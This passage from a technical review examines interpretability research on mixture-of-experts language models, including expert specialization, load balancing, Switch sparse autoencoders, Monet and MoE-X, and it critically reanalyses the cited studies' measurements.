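Here $a_t$ is the neuron's activation on token $t$, $g_t$ is the router's weight on the neuron's expert, and $v$ is the vector the neuron writes. In six models, two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of their top 6.25% of neurons in each layer, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%. Random selection would give about 6%.

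For a given domain, between 13% and 23% of experts held more than their share of the neurons specific to that domain. Together these experts held 66% to 83% of those neurons, and the router favoured them on text from that domain. The same experts also served other domains, partly with different neurons. Routing counts can therefore vary by domain even though the experts are not clearly divided by domain.

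The measure includes the router's weight, so when the router favours an expert for medical text, the scores of all that expert's neurons rise. This cannot explain the whole result, because the overlap between samples of the same kind was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than it would be if each expert had contributed the same number of neurons, chosen at random. Zhou and colleagues also found that multiple-choice and free-text samples with similar content shared only 35% of their neurons, so some apparent domain experts may really respond to format.

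### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that a small "standing committee" of experts does most of the work in every domain. They studied OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine domains. For each layer, they took these steps:

1. Record the router's weights on all experts, by default at the last token of each question.
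2. Average the weights over the questions in each domain.
3. List the $k$ experts with the highest averages in each domain, where $k$ is the number the model uses per token.

They compared the lists for two domains by Jaccard similarity, the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average was about 0.87 in all three models. Two lists of eight that share seven experts have a similarity of $7/9\approx0.78$, so an average of 0.87 means that most pairs of domains shared at least seven.

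They also averaged each expert's weight over all domains and computed the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. For $E$ experts with average weights $c_i$, it is

$$G=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\lvert c_i-c_j\rvert}{2E\sum_i c_i}$$

It is 0 if all experts have equal weight and close to 1 if a single expert has all of it. Across layers and models it ranged from 0.88 to 0.96, which looks like extreme concentration. But if the same $k$ experts share the weight equally and the others have none, the formula gives $1-k/E$. This accounts for nearly the whole result:

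| Model | Experts | Active | Gini if the same $k$ experts share equally | Measured average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 0.875 | 0.896 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 0.906 | 0.921 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0.938 | 0.947 |

The Gini coefficient therefore adds little to the finding that the lists overlap. The committees' share of the weight also adds little, because the largest share in DeepSeek-V2-Lite was 70.5%, for a committee of four experts, and four of six equally weighted experts would have 67%.

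This concentration is compatible with balanced loads because balancing applies to all tokens, while the study measured one token per question. Suppose a layer has eight experts, two of them active for each token, and each question is 100 tokens long. Equal use gives each expert 25 tokens per question. If experts 1 and 2 each process the last token of every question and 24 of its other tokens, the loads can still be equal, but the Gini coefficient at the last token is 0.75. If all questions end in the same words, as multiple-choice prompts often do, the last token should activate similar experts whatever the subject.

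Similar endings probably don't explain everything. On web texts in ten languages, committees of one to four experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite still had 12% to 66% of the weight, depending on the layer. Wang, Xu and colleagues also found that question words such as "which" and function words such as "the" activated the same committee members in several domains, while chemical symbols and financial jargon were spread over many experts. This supports the view that much of the routing follows tokens and syntax.

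Suppressing the committee members in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite reduced correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and raised the share of questions left unanswered from 3% to more than a third. But the researchers did not suppress other experts with similar weights for comparison, so suppressing any heavily used expert might do as much damage.

They suggest that balancing losses may counteract a natural tendency towards centralization. Their experiments cannot test this because they did not compare models with different balancing rules. The overlap between domains is evidence about sparsely routed models in general.

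### Superposition inside experts

Even if an expert serves several domains, its individual neurons might still be easier to interpret than those of a dense network. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) studied this with small artificial networks like those of Elhage and colleagues. Each expert is trained to compress a list of concepts into a short vector and then rebuild the list. The router decides which experts process each input.

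In one comparison, a dense network stored 100 concepts in 20 dimensions, while mixture-of-experts networks divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. When concepts were rarely present, the dense network stored more concepts per dimension, so it had more superposition. Networks with more experts came closer to storing one concept per dimension. Two concepts interfere only if the same expert stores them, so dividing the network limits how many can interfere with one another.

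The mixture-of-experts models represented concepts more clearly than the dense network but rebuilt their inputs less accurately at every level of sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Chaudhari and colleagues call a concept "monosemantic" when its direction overlaps little with other directions, so a concept can qualify even if it is spread over several neurons that each respond to other concepts too.

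One group of researchers proposes defining specialization by concepts instead of by load. Under their definition, an expert is specialized in a concept if the router sends it inputs that contain only that concept and the expert stores the concept with little interference. They trained 100 randomly initialized networks with ten experts each and counted how many concepts each expert stored cleanly.

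| Concepts stored cleanly | Experts out of 1,000 | Average load | Load when these concepts are present | Load when only these concepts are present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 461 | – | – | – |
| One | 387 | 9.6% | 18% | 67% |
| Two | 138 | 9.6% | 30% | 96% |

The specialized experts each had a load of almost exactly 10%, as they would under equal use, but they processed far more of the inputs that contained their concepts. Load and specialization can therefore vary independently. In other runs, the researchers chose which concepts the router would initially send to each expert. Each expert then tended to store the most important of those concepts cleanly, so early routing can determine what an expert learns.

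Chaudhari and colleagues report using a load-balancing loss in their first experiments, which studied how representations change with the sparsity and importance of concepts. But they write in their discussion of limitations that they deliberately used no such loss at all. Their results support a link between sparse routing and reduced superposition, but because of this contradiction, they can't show whether balancing strengthens or weakens that link.

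### Probing single neurons

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in 12 language models. They chose 58 concepts, including parts of speech and features of LaTeX and code, and collected 5,000 tokens for each, half of them examples of the concept. They then trained $k$-sparse probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept from only $k$ neurons, using the neurons whose average activation differed most between examples and other tokens. If a probe works well with $k=1$, a single neuron tracks the concept.

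Probes on experts often scored nearly perfectly with one neuron, while probes on dense models needed more neurons. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token, scored higher than OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family, so a larger total parameter count cannot explain the advantage. Scores were also higher in models that activate a smaller share of their experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates a sixteenth of its experts, scored higher than Mixtral, which activates a quarter.

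However, the design favours the mixture-of-experts models. The researchers trained probes on every layer of each dense model and on every expert in every layer of each mixture-of-experts model, then reported the best result for each concept. They also tested each expert only on the tokens the router had sent to it.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that every probe has a true accuracy of 80%, all experts have equal loads, and different probes make independent errors. The researchers tested on a quarter of the tokens. If they also used those tokens to choose the best probe, the reported accuracy would be roughly as follows.

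| | Dense model with 32 layers | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Probes to choose from | 32 | 6,144 |
| Test tokens per probe | 1,250 | About 78 |
| Accuracy of the best probe | 82% | 95% |

Real probes have correlated errors, so the actual bias is probably smaller. But the same bias affects the trend with sparsity. Mixtral has 256 experts in total, OLMoE has 1,024 and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144, so the sparser models also offered more chances to find a good probe.

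Filtering by the router can also raise the F1 scores that Herbst and colleagues used, because F1 depends on how common the concept is among the test tokens. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are examples of the concept, a probe that labels every token positive has an F1 score of 0.95. On a balanced sample, it would score 0.67. Unless the researchers rebalanced the tokens for each expert, the router's filtering could account for part of the neurons' apparent clarity.

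A stricter test would choose the expert on separate tokens and score it on the whole sample, treating its neurons as inactive on tokens the router sent elsewhere. The toy models make it plausible that expert neurons really are cleaner, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Herbst and colleagues did not vary balancing, so their comparison concerns only sparse routing.

### Labels for whole experts

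Herbst and colleagues next labeled whole experts. For each expert, they found the 20 text passages containing its largest single contributions to the model, measured by the norm of its weighted output. One language model wrote a one-sentence label from these passages, and a second used the label to distinguish passages on which the expert was active from passages on which other experts were active. Most labels in OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B had F1 scores above 0.8.

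Many labels described narrow tasks. One OLMoE expert closes LaTeX environments, another completes chemical suffixes such as "-amine", and a Qwen3 expert responds to Iranian provinces and districts. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in fine-grained tasks, and that neither domains nor tokens fully describe this specialization.

But balancing makes it unlikely that these labels describe everything the experts do. If all experts were used equally, an OLMoE expert would process one token in eight and a Qwen3 expert one in 16. Iranian districts account for far less than a sixteenth of ordinary text. Even if the expert with that label received only a tenth of an equal share, it would process one token in 160, and most of those tokens would have to be about something else. The labels describe the passages in which an expert contributes most, much as the strongest activations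 of a crowded latent show only part of what it represents.

The researchers also tested whether the labels predict an expert's behaviour on new text. For 30 OLMoE experts, they used the labels to write prompts in which each expert should promote a particular next word. The expert was usually among the eight largest contributors to that word's score. OLMoE activates only eight experts per layer, so this mostly confirms that the router selected the expert. On prompts written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, close to the 87.5% expected if all experts were used equally. The labels therefore predict when the router will select an expert, but the test doesn't show how much else the expert does.

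Herbst and colleagues compared specialization at different levels of detail by grouping the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measuring how far the words each expert promotes differ from the layer's average. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad domains. Splitting clusters can't lower this kind of score, so the size of the gap matters more than its direction. A large gap shows that experts favour particular words within broad groups, but an expert with six unrelated narrow specialties would also produce a large gap.

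Lasy and colleagues argue that experts have many unrelated specialties, and call this the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis. For each expert in one late layer of gpt-oss-20b and one of OLMoE, they found the 20 SAE latents that best predict when the router selects it. They then sorted the latents' descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If each expert handled one coherent domain, its 20 latents should fall into a single cluster, while 20 random latents would fall into about 16.6. The averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, so an expert's specialties are more closely related than chance would predict but still cover many subjects.

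Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why one expert handles unrelated subjects. Such subjects rarely occur together, so the expert can handle them with separate transformations that seldom interfere. Balancing over small batches also spreads each subject over many experts. The researchers did not train models with different balancing scopes, so their clusters are not evidence for one cause over the other.

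### Regions without a name

Some specialties may not correspond to anything people would name. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick start from the fact that a router is a linear map. Let $W$ be the matrix whose rows are the router's vectors $w_i$. For two tokens with vectors $x$ and $x'$, the scores satisfy

$$\lVert Wx-Wx'\rVert\le\lVert W\rVert\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

where $\lVert W\rVert$ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a vector. Two tokens with similar vectors must therefore receive similar scores. The paper's first proposition is a sharper version of this bound, which concentrates on the directions along which the vectors vary most. In five models, tokens with similar vectors did receive similar scores.

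Similar scores usually lead to similar experts, but a small change can reverse the order of two nearly tied experts. When the researchers kept only the 1,200 strongest of 2,048 directions, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens.

Tokens sent to the same experts need not have similar vectors, although Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick describe similar vectors as both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use. In a router with 128 experts and vectors of length 2,048, at least 1,920 directions have no effect on the choice of expert. Tokens can differ greatly along these directions and still go to the same experts, and the researchers' own plots include many dissimilar tokens with similar scores. An expert's tokens may therefore have little in common beyond the directions that affect routing.

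Researchers tested whether expert use follows meaning by examining how three mixture-of-experts models routed solutions to 30 competition mathematics questions, written by 60 language models. For each solution, they listed the smallest set of experts that together accounted for 80% of expert use. The sets for different models' solutions to the same question overlapped by about 60%, measured by Jaccard similarity. The overlap was about the same for one model's solutions to different questions, and considerably higher for one model's repeated solutions to the same question.

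A model's way of writing therefore seems to affect routing about as much as the question does. This provides little evidence about broad domains, because all the questions were mathematical. The 60% figure is also hard to judge without knowing how many experts were in each set. If a text used all experts equally, its set would contain 80% of them, and two random sets of that size would share 67%. Random sets with half of the experts would share only 33%.

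Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, studied the shape of the regions directly. For each expert, they found the subspace spanned by the 128 directions along which its tokens vary most. They then divided the distance between different experts' subspaces by the typical distance between an expert's subspace and those of small neighbourhoods within its region. A ratio well above 1 would mean that experts handle clearly separate directions. In six models the ratio was between 0.78 and 1.06, so an expert's subspace was about as far from other experts' subspaces as from those of neighbourhoods within its own region.

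The overlap does not make experts interchangeable. Tian and colleagues measured how much of each token's vector lay outside the directions of its selected experts. With alternative sets of experts that had similar loads, more of the vector lay outside in all 18 layers tested, by a median of 28%. The method also subtracts each expert's average input before comparing subspaces, so two experts whose tokens lie in different places but vary along the same directions would count as overlapping.

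These results are consistent with experts that cover overlapping regions, within which the router still makes useful distinctions. They do not rule out human-readable specialties within those regions. The neurons studied by Zhou and colleagues and the latents studied by Lasy and colleagues suggest that there are many such specialties, although one label cannot describe them all.

### What balancing does to the router

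Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick's second proposition is about balancing itself. Suppose there are $E$ experts and the vectors of $T$ tokens share a common part $\mu$, so that $x_t=\mu+\xi_t$, where the individual parts $\xi_t$ average to zero.

1. Use a simplified balancing loss, the squared distance between the average routing probabilities and equal probabilities:

$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{E}\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_i(x_t)-\frac1E\right)^2$$

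2. Assume that all scores are small. The softmax is then approximately linear, and with $\bar s$ as the average score over experts,

$$p_i\approx\frac1E\bigl(1+s_i-\bar s\bigr)$$

3. Average over the tokens. The scores are linear in $x_t$, so the individual parts cancel and only $w_i\cdot\mu$ remains.

4. Insert the result into the loss, with $m$ as the average of $w_i\cdot\mu$ over the experts:

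$$L\approx\frac1{E^2}\sum_{i=1}^{E}\bigl(w_i\cdot\mu-m\bigr)^2$$

The loss is lowest when $w_i\cdot\mu$ is the same for every expert. The shared part then raises or lowers all scores equally, so the router selects experts based only on how tokens differ. For example, if four experts receive scores of 0.2, 0, 0 and $-0.2$ from the shared part, their average probabilities are about 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%. Making the four scores equal brings each probability to 25%.

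This could explain why balancing within small batches prevents specialization by subject. Suppose the average vector is $\mu+c$ in code and $\mu-c$ in prose. Balancing each text separately requires both averages to give every expert the same score. Their difference, $2c$, must then also give every expert the same score, so the router can't use $c$ to distinguish code from prose. Balancing both texts together constrains only $\mu$, so the router can still use $c$.

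The proof assumes small scores and a router trained only to balance load. A real router also learns to improve predictions, so Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick expect the load-balancing loss to weaken the shared direction's influence without removing it. They looked for this effect in gpt-oss-20b, which has a load-balancing loss, and Trinity-Mini-Base, which uses a balancing bias instead. In gpt-oss-20b, the token vectors became more alike in deeper layers, but after layer 11 the router's scores did not become correspondingly more alike, and the router's rows had little weight along the shared direction. The router in Trinity-Mini-Base did not suppress the shared direction in this way.

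The optimizer could also explain the contrast, because gpt-oss-20b's developers used AdamW and Trinity-Mini's used Muon. Trinity-Mini's router also had less to suppress, because the model's token vectors did not become more alike with depth. A second pair, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight, shares an architecture but again differs in both optimizer and balancing rule.

The measurement records how much weight the router's rows have along the shared direction $\mu$, while the proposition only requires that weight to be equal across experts. The similar rows that Ahrac and colleagues found in their model with a load-balancing loss could therefore satisfy the proposition even if each had a large component along $\mu$. A load-balancing loss and a balancing bias can both stop $\mu$ from overloading particular experts, but the loss has to do it through the router's weights, while the bias can cancel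 unequal scores from $\mu$ without changing the rows.

Ahrac and colleagues offer a more direct comparison, since their two models started from the same initial weights and differed only in the balancing rule and the z-loss. They argue that a router row and its expert come to match because the same tokens train both, and that the balancing loss breaks this match.

Their results for existing models suggest that the loss weakens this match but doesn't destroy it. In OLMoE, which was trained with both a load-balancing loss and a z-loss, higher router scores still went with stronger activity inside the selected expert. The researchers also removed the router's direction from the selected experts' inputs while keeping the selection fixed. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the prediction loss by 1.6 to 54 times the median increase from removing other directions that the experts read. The router's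 direction therefore still carried information that those experts used, although the experiment doesn't identify which concepts it represented.

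## Dictionaries and interpretable models built from experts

Researchers have divided the latents of an SAE among experts and designed language models in which each expert or neuron is meant to represent one concept. In these systems, a balancing rule acts directly on the units that people want to interpret.

### The Switch SAE

Large TopK dictionaries are expensive mainly because the encoder has to compute a pre-activation for every latent. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore divided the dictionary among $N$ small SAEs, the experts. For each activation vector $x$:

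1. A router computes a probability $p_i(x)$ for each expert, using a softmax.
2. It sends the vector to the expert $i^*$ with the highest probability.
3. This expert works like an ordinary TopK SAE but computes pre-activations for its own latents only.
4. The SAE multiplies the expert's output by its probability, which gives the router a gradient, and adds the shared bias $b$:

$$\hat{x}=p_{i^*}(x)\,W^{\text{dec}}_{i^*}\,\text{TopK}\bigl(W^{\text{enc}}_{i^*}(x-b)\bigr)+b$$

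The usual load-balancing loss pushes the router to send the same number of vectors to each expert. It does not balance the use of latents within an expert, so an expert with a full share of vectors can still contain dead latents.

Mudide and colleagues compared these SAEs with TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small.

| Comparison | Latents, TopK | Latents, Switch | Error of the Switch SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
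| Equal compute | 24,576 | 49,152 to 196,608 | Lower |
| Equal dictionary size | 24,576 | 24,576 | Slightly higher, with 1/16 to 1/128 of the compute |

With 32 active latents, a Switch SAE could often match a TopK SAE's error with about a tenth of the training compute, but it needed more latents in total. This gap narrowed as the dictionaries grew, and it was small for residual streams and larger elsewhere. On the feed-forward output of layer 2, the TopK SAE preserved 89% of the language model's performance, while a Switch SAE with the same dictionary size preserved 70%.

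### One concept, sixteen latents

The extra latents are probably needed because experts have to learn some of the same concepts. Suppose 16 experts share 24,576 latents and the router divides text by subject. Commas occur in every subject, and only one expert processes each token, so every expert needs its own comma latent. If commas make up 5% of the tokens in every subject and the loads are equal, each copy fires on 0.31% of all tokens. This is an ordinary frequency, since the average latent fires on 0.26% of tokens with an L0 of 64. None of the 16 copies is dead or dense.

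If 100 concepts occur in every subject, the dictionary uses 1,600 latents for them, 1,500 more than a TopK SAE would need. Sending all commas to one expert would not help, because that expert would then need latents for every subject in which commas occur. Mudide and colleagues point out that concepts cannot be perfectly divided into groups that never occur together.

Load balancing affects how many latents are copies of latents in other experts. If a collapsed router sent everything to one of 16 experts, there would be no copies across experts, but 15/16 of the dictionary would be dead. Equal loads put those latents to use, but some become copies, and these can include latents for concepts that belong to a single subject. If half of all text were code, eight experts would have to process code, and each would need its own latent for closing brackets. Some of this spreading is useful because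 a common subject may need more latents than one expert has.

Mudide and colleagues counted a latent as a copy if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another latent's. About 0% of latents were copies in TopK SAEs and 5% to 10% in most Switch SAEs, with fewer copies at high L0. The share of wasted capacity is smaller, because one latent in each group of copies is still needed. If 10% of latents are copies, the dictionary loses 5% of its capacity when they come in pairs and 9.4% when they come in groups of 16.

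The threshold misses less exact copies, such as a comma latent that also adds a little of the "code" feature to its output. When each latent in a 16-expert SAE was matched with the most similar latent in another expert, the average similarity reached about 0.5 for some pairs of experts, compared with about 0.2 for random blocks of a TopK dictionary.

Copies can also distort interpretability scores. At equal dictionary size, descriptions of Switch latents made it easier to recognize texts on which the latent fires but led to more false alarms on other texts. Mudide and colleagues suspect that the Switch SAEs contain many copies of frequent latents, which are easy to detect and prone to false alarms. An average over latents includes every copy, so 16 copies of a well-described comma latent count 16 times.

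It is unknown how much of the duplication comes from balancing. Mudide and colleagues varied the weight of the balancing loss from 0.001 to 100, but they report only the reconstruction error, which did not depend strongly on the weight. Counting copies and dead latents at each weight would answer the question.

*Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) offers indirect evidence that balancing can hide redundancy from anyone who looks only at how much each expert is used. Its experts are linear functions, not dictionaries, and its simulations use known true experts. When the researchers trained without a balancing penalty, they could then remove the experts with the smallest learned weights. With the penalty, the router used all the experts more evenly, which left "nothing to prune". The penalty could also make training fail more often, even when the true experts were equally common.

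### Several experts per input

Activating a second expert could make many copies unnecessary, since one expert can supply the comma latent while another supplies the one for the subject. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this with the Scale SAE in *Beyond Redundancy*. Its router selects at least two experts, and TopK then ranks the latents of all selected experts together, so one expert may contribute a single latent and another dozens.

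The Scale SAE keeps the load-balancing loss, so common concepts may still need latents in several experts. If $e$ of $N$ experts are active for each token and all have equal loads, each expert processes a fraction $e/N$ of the tokens. A concept that occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens then needs latents in at least $pN/e$ experts. With two of 64 experts active, commas need at least two experts, and a concept that occurs on half of all tokens needs at least 16.

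The second change, called feature scaling, exaggerates the differences between latents in the same expert. If $\bar w$ is the average of the expert's encoder rows, each row $w_j$ becomes

$$\bar w+(1+\omega)(w_j-\bar w)$$

Training sets $\omega$, and it always ended up positive.

Xu and colleagues also count a latent as redundant if its similarity to another exceeds 0.9. They report 99% less redundancy than in existing SAEs with experts, and 24% lower reconstruction error. If 5% to 10% of the latents in the existing SAEs were redundant, as in the earlier experiments, a 99% reduction would leave 12 to 25 redundant latents out of 24,576. Activating a second expert greatly reduced redundancy, while activating more than two improved reconstruction only slightly. Feature scaling removed more than half of the redundant latents at an L0 of 16.

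Redundant latents probably do not explain the whole difference in error, though Xu and colleagues blame them. In these experiments, a Switch SAE with 24,576 latents failed to beat a TopK SAE with 768. Even if a tenth of its latents were copies, the Switch SAE would have about 29 times as many distinct ones. Xu and colleagues also found that training with a single active expert was unstable, which may explain more of the difference.

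Their results show that experts can still specialize under a balancing loss. All the SAEs had the same kind of balancing loss, but on 1,500 past-tense verbs, those with several active experts relied mostly on a few experts, while the one with a single active expert spread the verbs evenly across its experts. The experiments varied the number of active experts and the scaling but not the balancing, so they can't show whether a weaker loss would have left fewer copies.

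### Monet

Language models can also have enough experts for each to be narrow. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, gave every layer 262,144 experts. One version of the model stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves and treats every combination as an expert:

$$E_{ij}(x)=V_j\,\sigma(U_i x+b_i)+c_j$$

Here $\sigma$ is the expert's nonlinear function. One router scores the first halves and another scores the second halves. The weight of expert $(i,j)$ is the product of its two halves' weights. Another version, which splits the experts lengthwise, did better on benchmarks but still slightly worse than dense models of similar size.

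Monet adds a uniformity loss, which is lowest when all halves receive equal weight on average, and an ambiguity loss, which is lowest when the router gives all the weight on each token to a single half. The uniformity loss balances halves rather than experts. If 50% of tokens used expert (1,1) and the rest used expert (2,2), all four halves would have equal loads, but experts (1,2) and (2,1) would never be used. Their weights would still be trained, because each of their halves is also part of an expert in use.

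Park and colleagues varied the weight of the two losses together.

| Weight of both losses | Uniformity loss | Ambiguity loss | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.433 | 0.611 | 0.505 |
| 0.0002 | 6.347 | 0.584 | 0.505 |
| 0.001 | 6.280 | 0.497 | 0.510 |
| 0.005 | 6.262 | 0.260 | 0.502 |

With 512 halves, the lowest possible uniformity loss is $\ln 512\approx 6.238$, so use was already fairly even without either loss. This may be because Monet's router normalizes its scores over each batch. If every half's scores have the same average and spread, all halves should pass a common threshold about equally often. The experiment therefore has no truly unbalanced model. It also doesn't separate the effects of the two losses or measure interpretability at different loss weights.

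The main interpretability tests removed groups of experts. Park and colleagues assigned an expert to one of 14 domains if the router's probability for it was at least twice as high there as in any other domain. About a third of all experts met this condition. Removing a domain's experts gave these changes in accuracy on MMLU questions from the same domain:

| Domain | Experts removed, all layers | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
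|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 39,551 | 40.5% | 35.8% |
| Chemistry | 30,155 | 29.6% | 24.1% |
| Computer science | 28,766 | 28.3% | 27.3% |
| History | 118,407 | 39.3% | 37.2% |

Accuracy in other domains changed by at most 2.4 percentage points. But guessing gives 25% on this exam, so accuracy in chemistry and computer science had little room to fall.

The same test on a model for code gave clearer results. Removing the Python experts lowered the share of Python problems the model solved within 100 attempts by 30.6 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.1 points for five other languages. Removing the JavaScript experts lowered the JavaScript score by only 9.1 points, although there were three times as many JavaScript experts as Python experts.

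These tests show that groups of thousands of experts are specific to a domain or language, but they provide much less evidence about single experts. For example, Park and colleagues present an expert for "Bay Areas", but seven of its ten listed activations are on the word "Water", in names such as "San Diego County Water Authority".

Experts may also have a different meaning in combination than they do alone. A reader of *Interpretable by Construction*, a status report on a project that builds on Monet, gives the example of two units that mean "dog" and "cat" separately but "bird" together. The project's author proposes checking whether pairs of experts are active together more often than chance predicts. Such pairs would be worth examining, but their co-activation would not prove that they have a combined meaning, because some concepts tend to occur together.

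### MoE-X

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, kept the number of experts small and tried to make the neurons inside them clearer. Their model, MoE-X, has eight experts per layer, two of them active. The experts use ReLU, so many neurons are exactly zero on any given token. The router selects the experts that should have the fewest active neurons. For an expert with $D$ neurons, it estimates their number as

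$$D\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are now the mean and standard deviation of the neurons' values before ReLU, predicted from the expert's weights without running it.

This rule could cause routing collapse, because selecting an expert also trains its neurons to be active less often, which makes the router more likely to select it again. MoE-X includes a load-balancing loss with a weight of 0.001 to counteract this feedback.

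The researchers trained models on chess games, where the board position provides known concepts. Coverage is the best F1 score that any neuron reaches for each property of the board, averaged over the properties. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons together reveal the position.

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet, first version | 0.312 | 0.528 |
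| Monet, second version | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Ordinary experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Ordinary experts with ReLU | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| Ordinary experts with the MoE-X router | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Both versions of Monet scored below the dense model. Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet's experts cannot specialize independently because they share halves with one another. In MoE-X, ReLU produced most of the gain in reconstruction but barely changed coverage compared with ordinary experts.

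Width may explain much of the advantage in coverage. MoE-X and the models with ordinary experts have 16,384 neurons in a layer, compared with 4,096 in the dense model, so they offer more chances to find a good match. In a preliminary experiment from the same paper, a dense model with 8,192 neurons reached a coverage of 0.53, higher than that of any model in the table.

On ordinary text, descriptions written by a language model predicted the activity of neurons in a small MoE-X about as well as they predicted the activity of SAE latents for GPT-2. The predictions were better for a medium-sized MoE-X. The ablation varied only ReLU and the router, so it doesn't isolate the effect of load balancing.

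### Wider limits and separate outputs

An interpretable model can be trained without requiring exactly equal loads. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) proposes a loss that penalizes an expert only if it receives less than 0.05% or more than 0.40% of the tokens. With 256 experts, an equal share is 0.39%, so almost every expert must be close to the upper limit to avoid the penalty, and at most six could be as low as 0.05%. The upper limit would have to be much higher to allow for concepts that differ greatly in frequency.

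In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) instead restricted the experts' outputs. Each of their 768 experts takes the whole activation vector as input but adds a number to only one of its 768 entries. The router selects 38 experts per token. The researchers had a language model describe each entry from passages where its value was especially high. They then scored how much better that description fitted new passages for the entry than descriptions of other entries did.

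| Model | Score of the model's own entries | Score of SAE latents | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.375 | 0.489 | 2.452 |
| Ordinary experts | 0.268 | – | 2.22 |
| One entry per expert | 0.523 | 0.556 | 2.417 |

The model with ordinary experts made the best predictions but had the least interpretable entries, as one might expect when all its experts write to the same entries. Mankash and colleagues scored only the layer's output, so this result is consistent with the evidence that neurons inside ordinary experts are clearer. If their experts were used equally, each would be active on about 5% of tokens, so descriptions based on the highest values may be as incomplete as the labels for ordinary experts.
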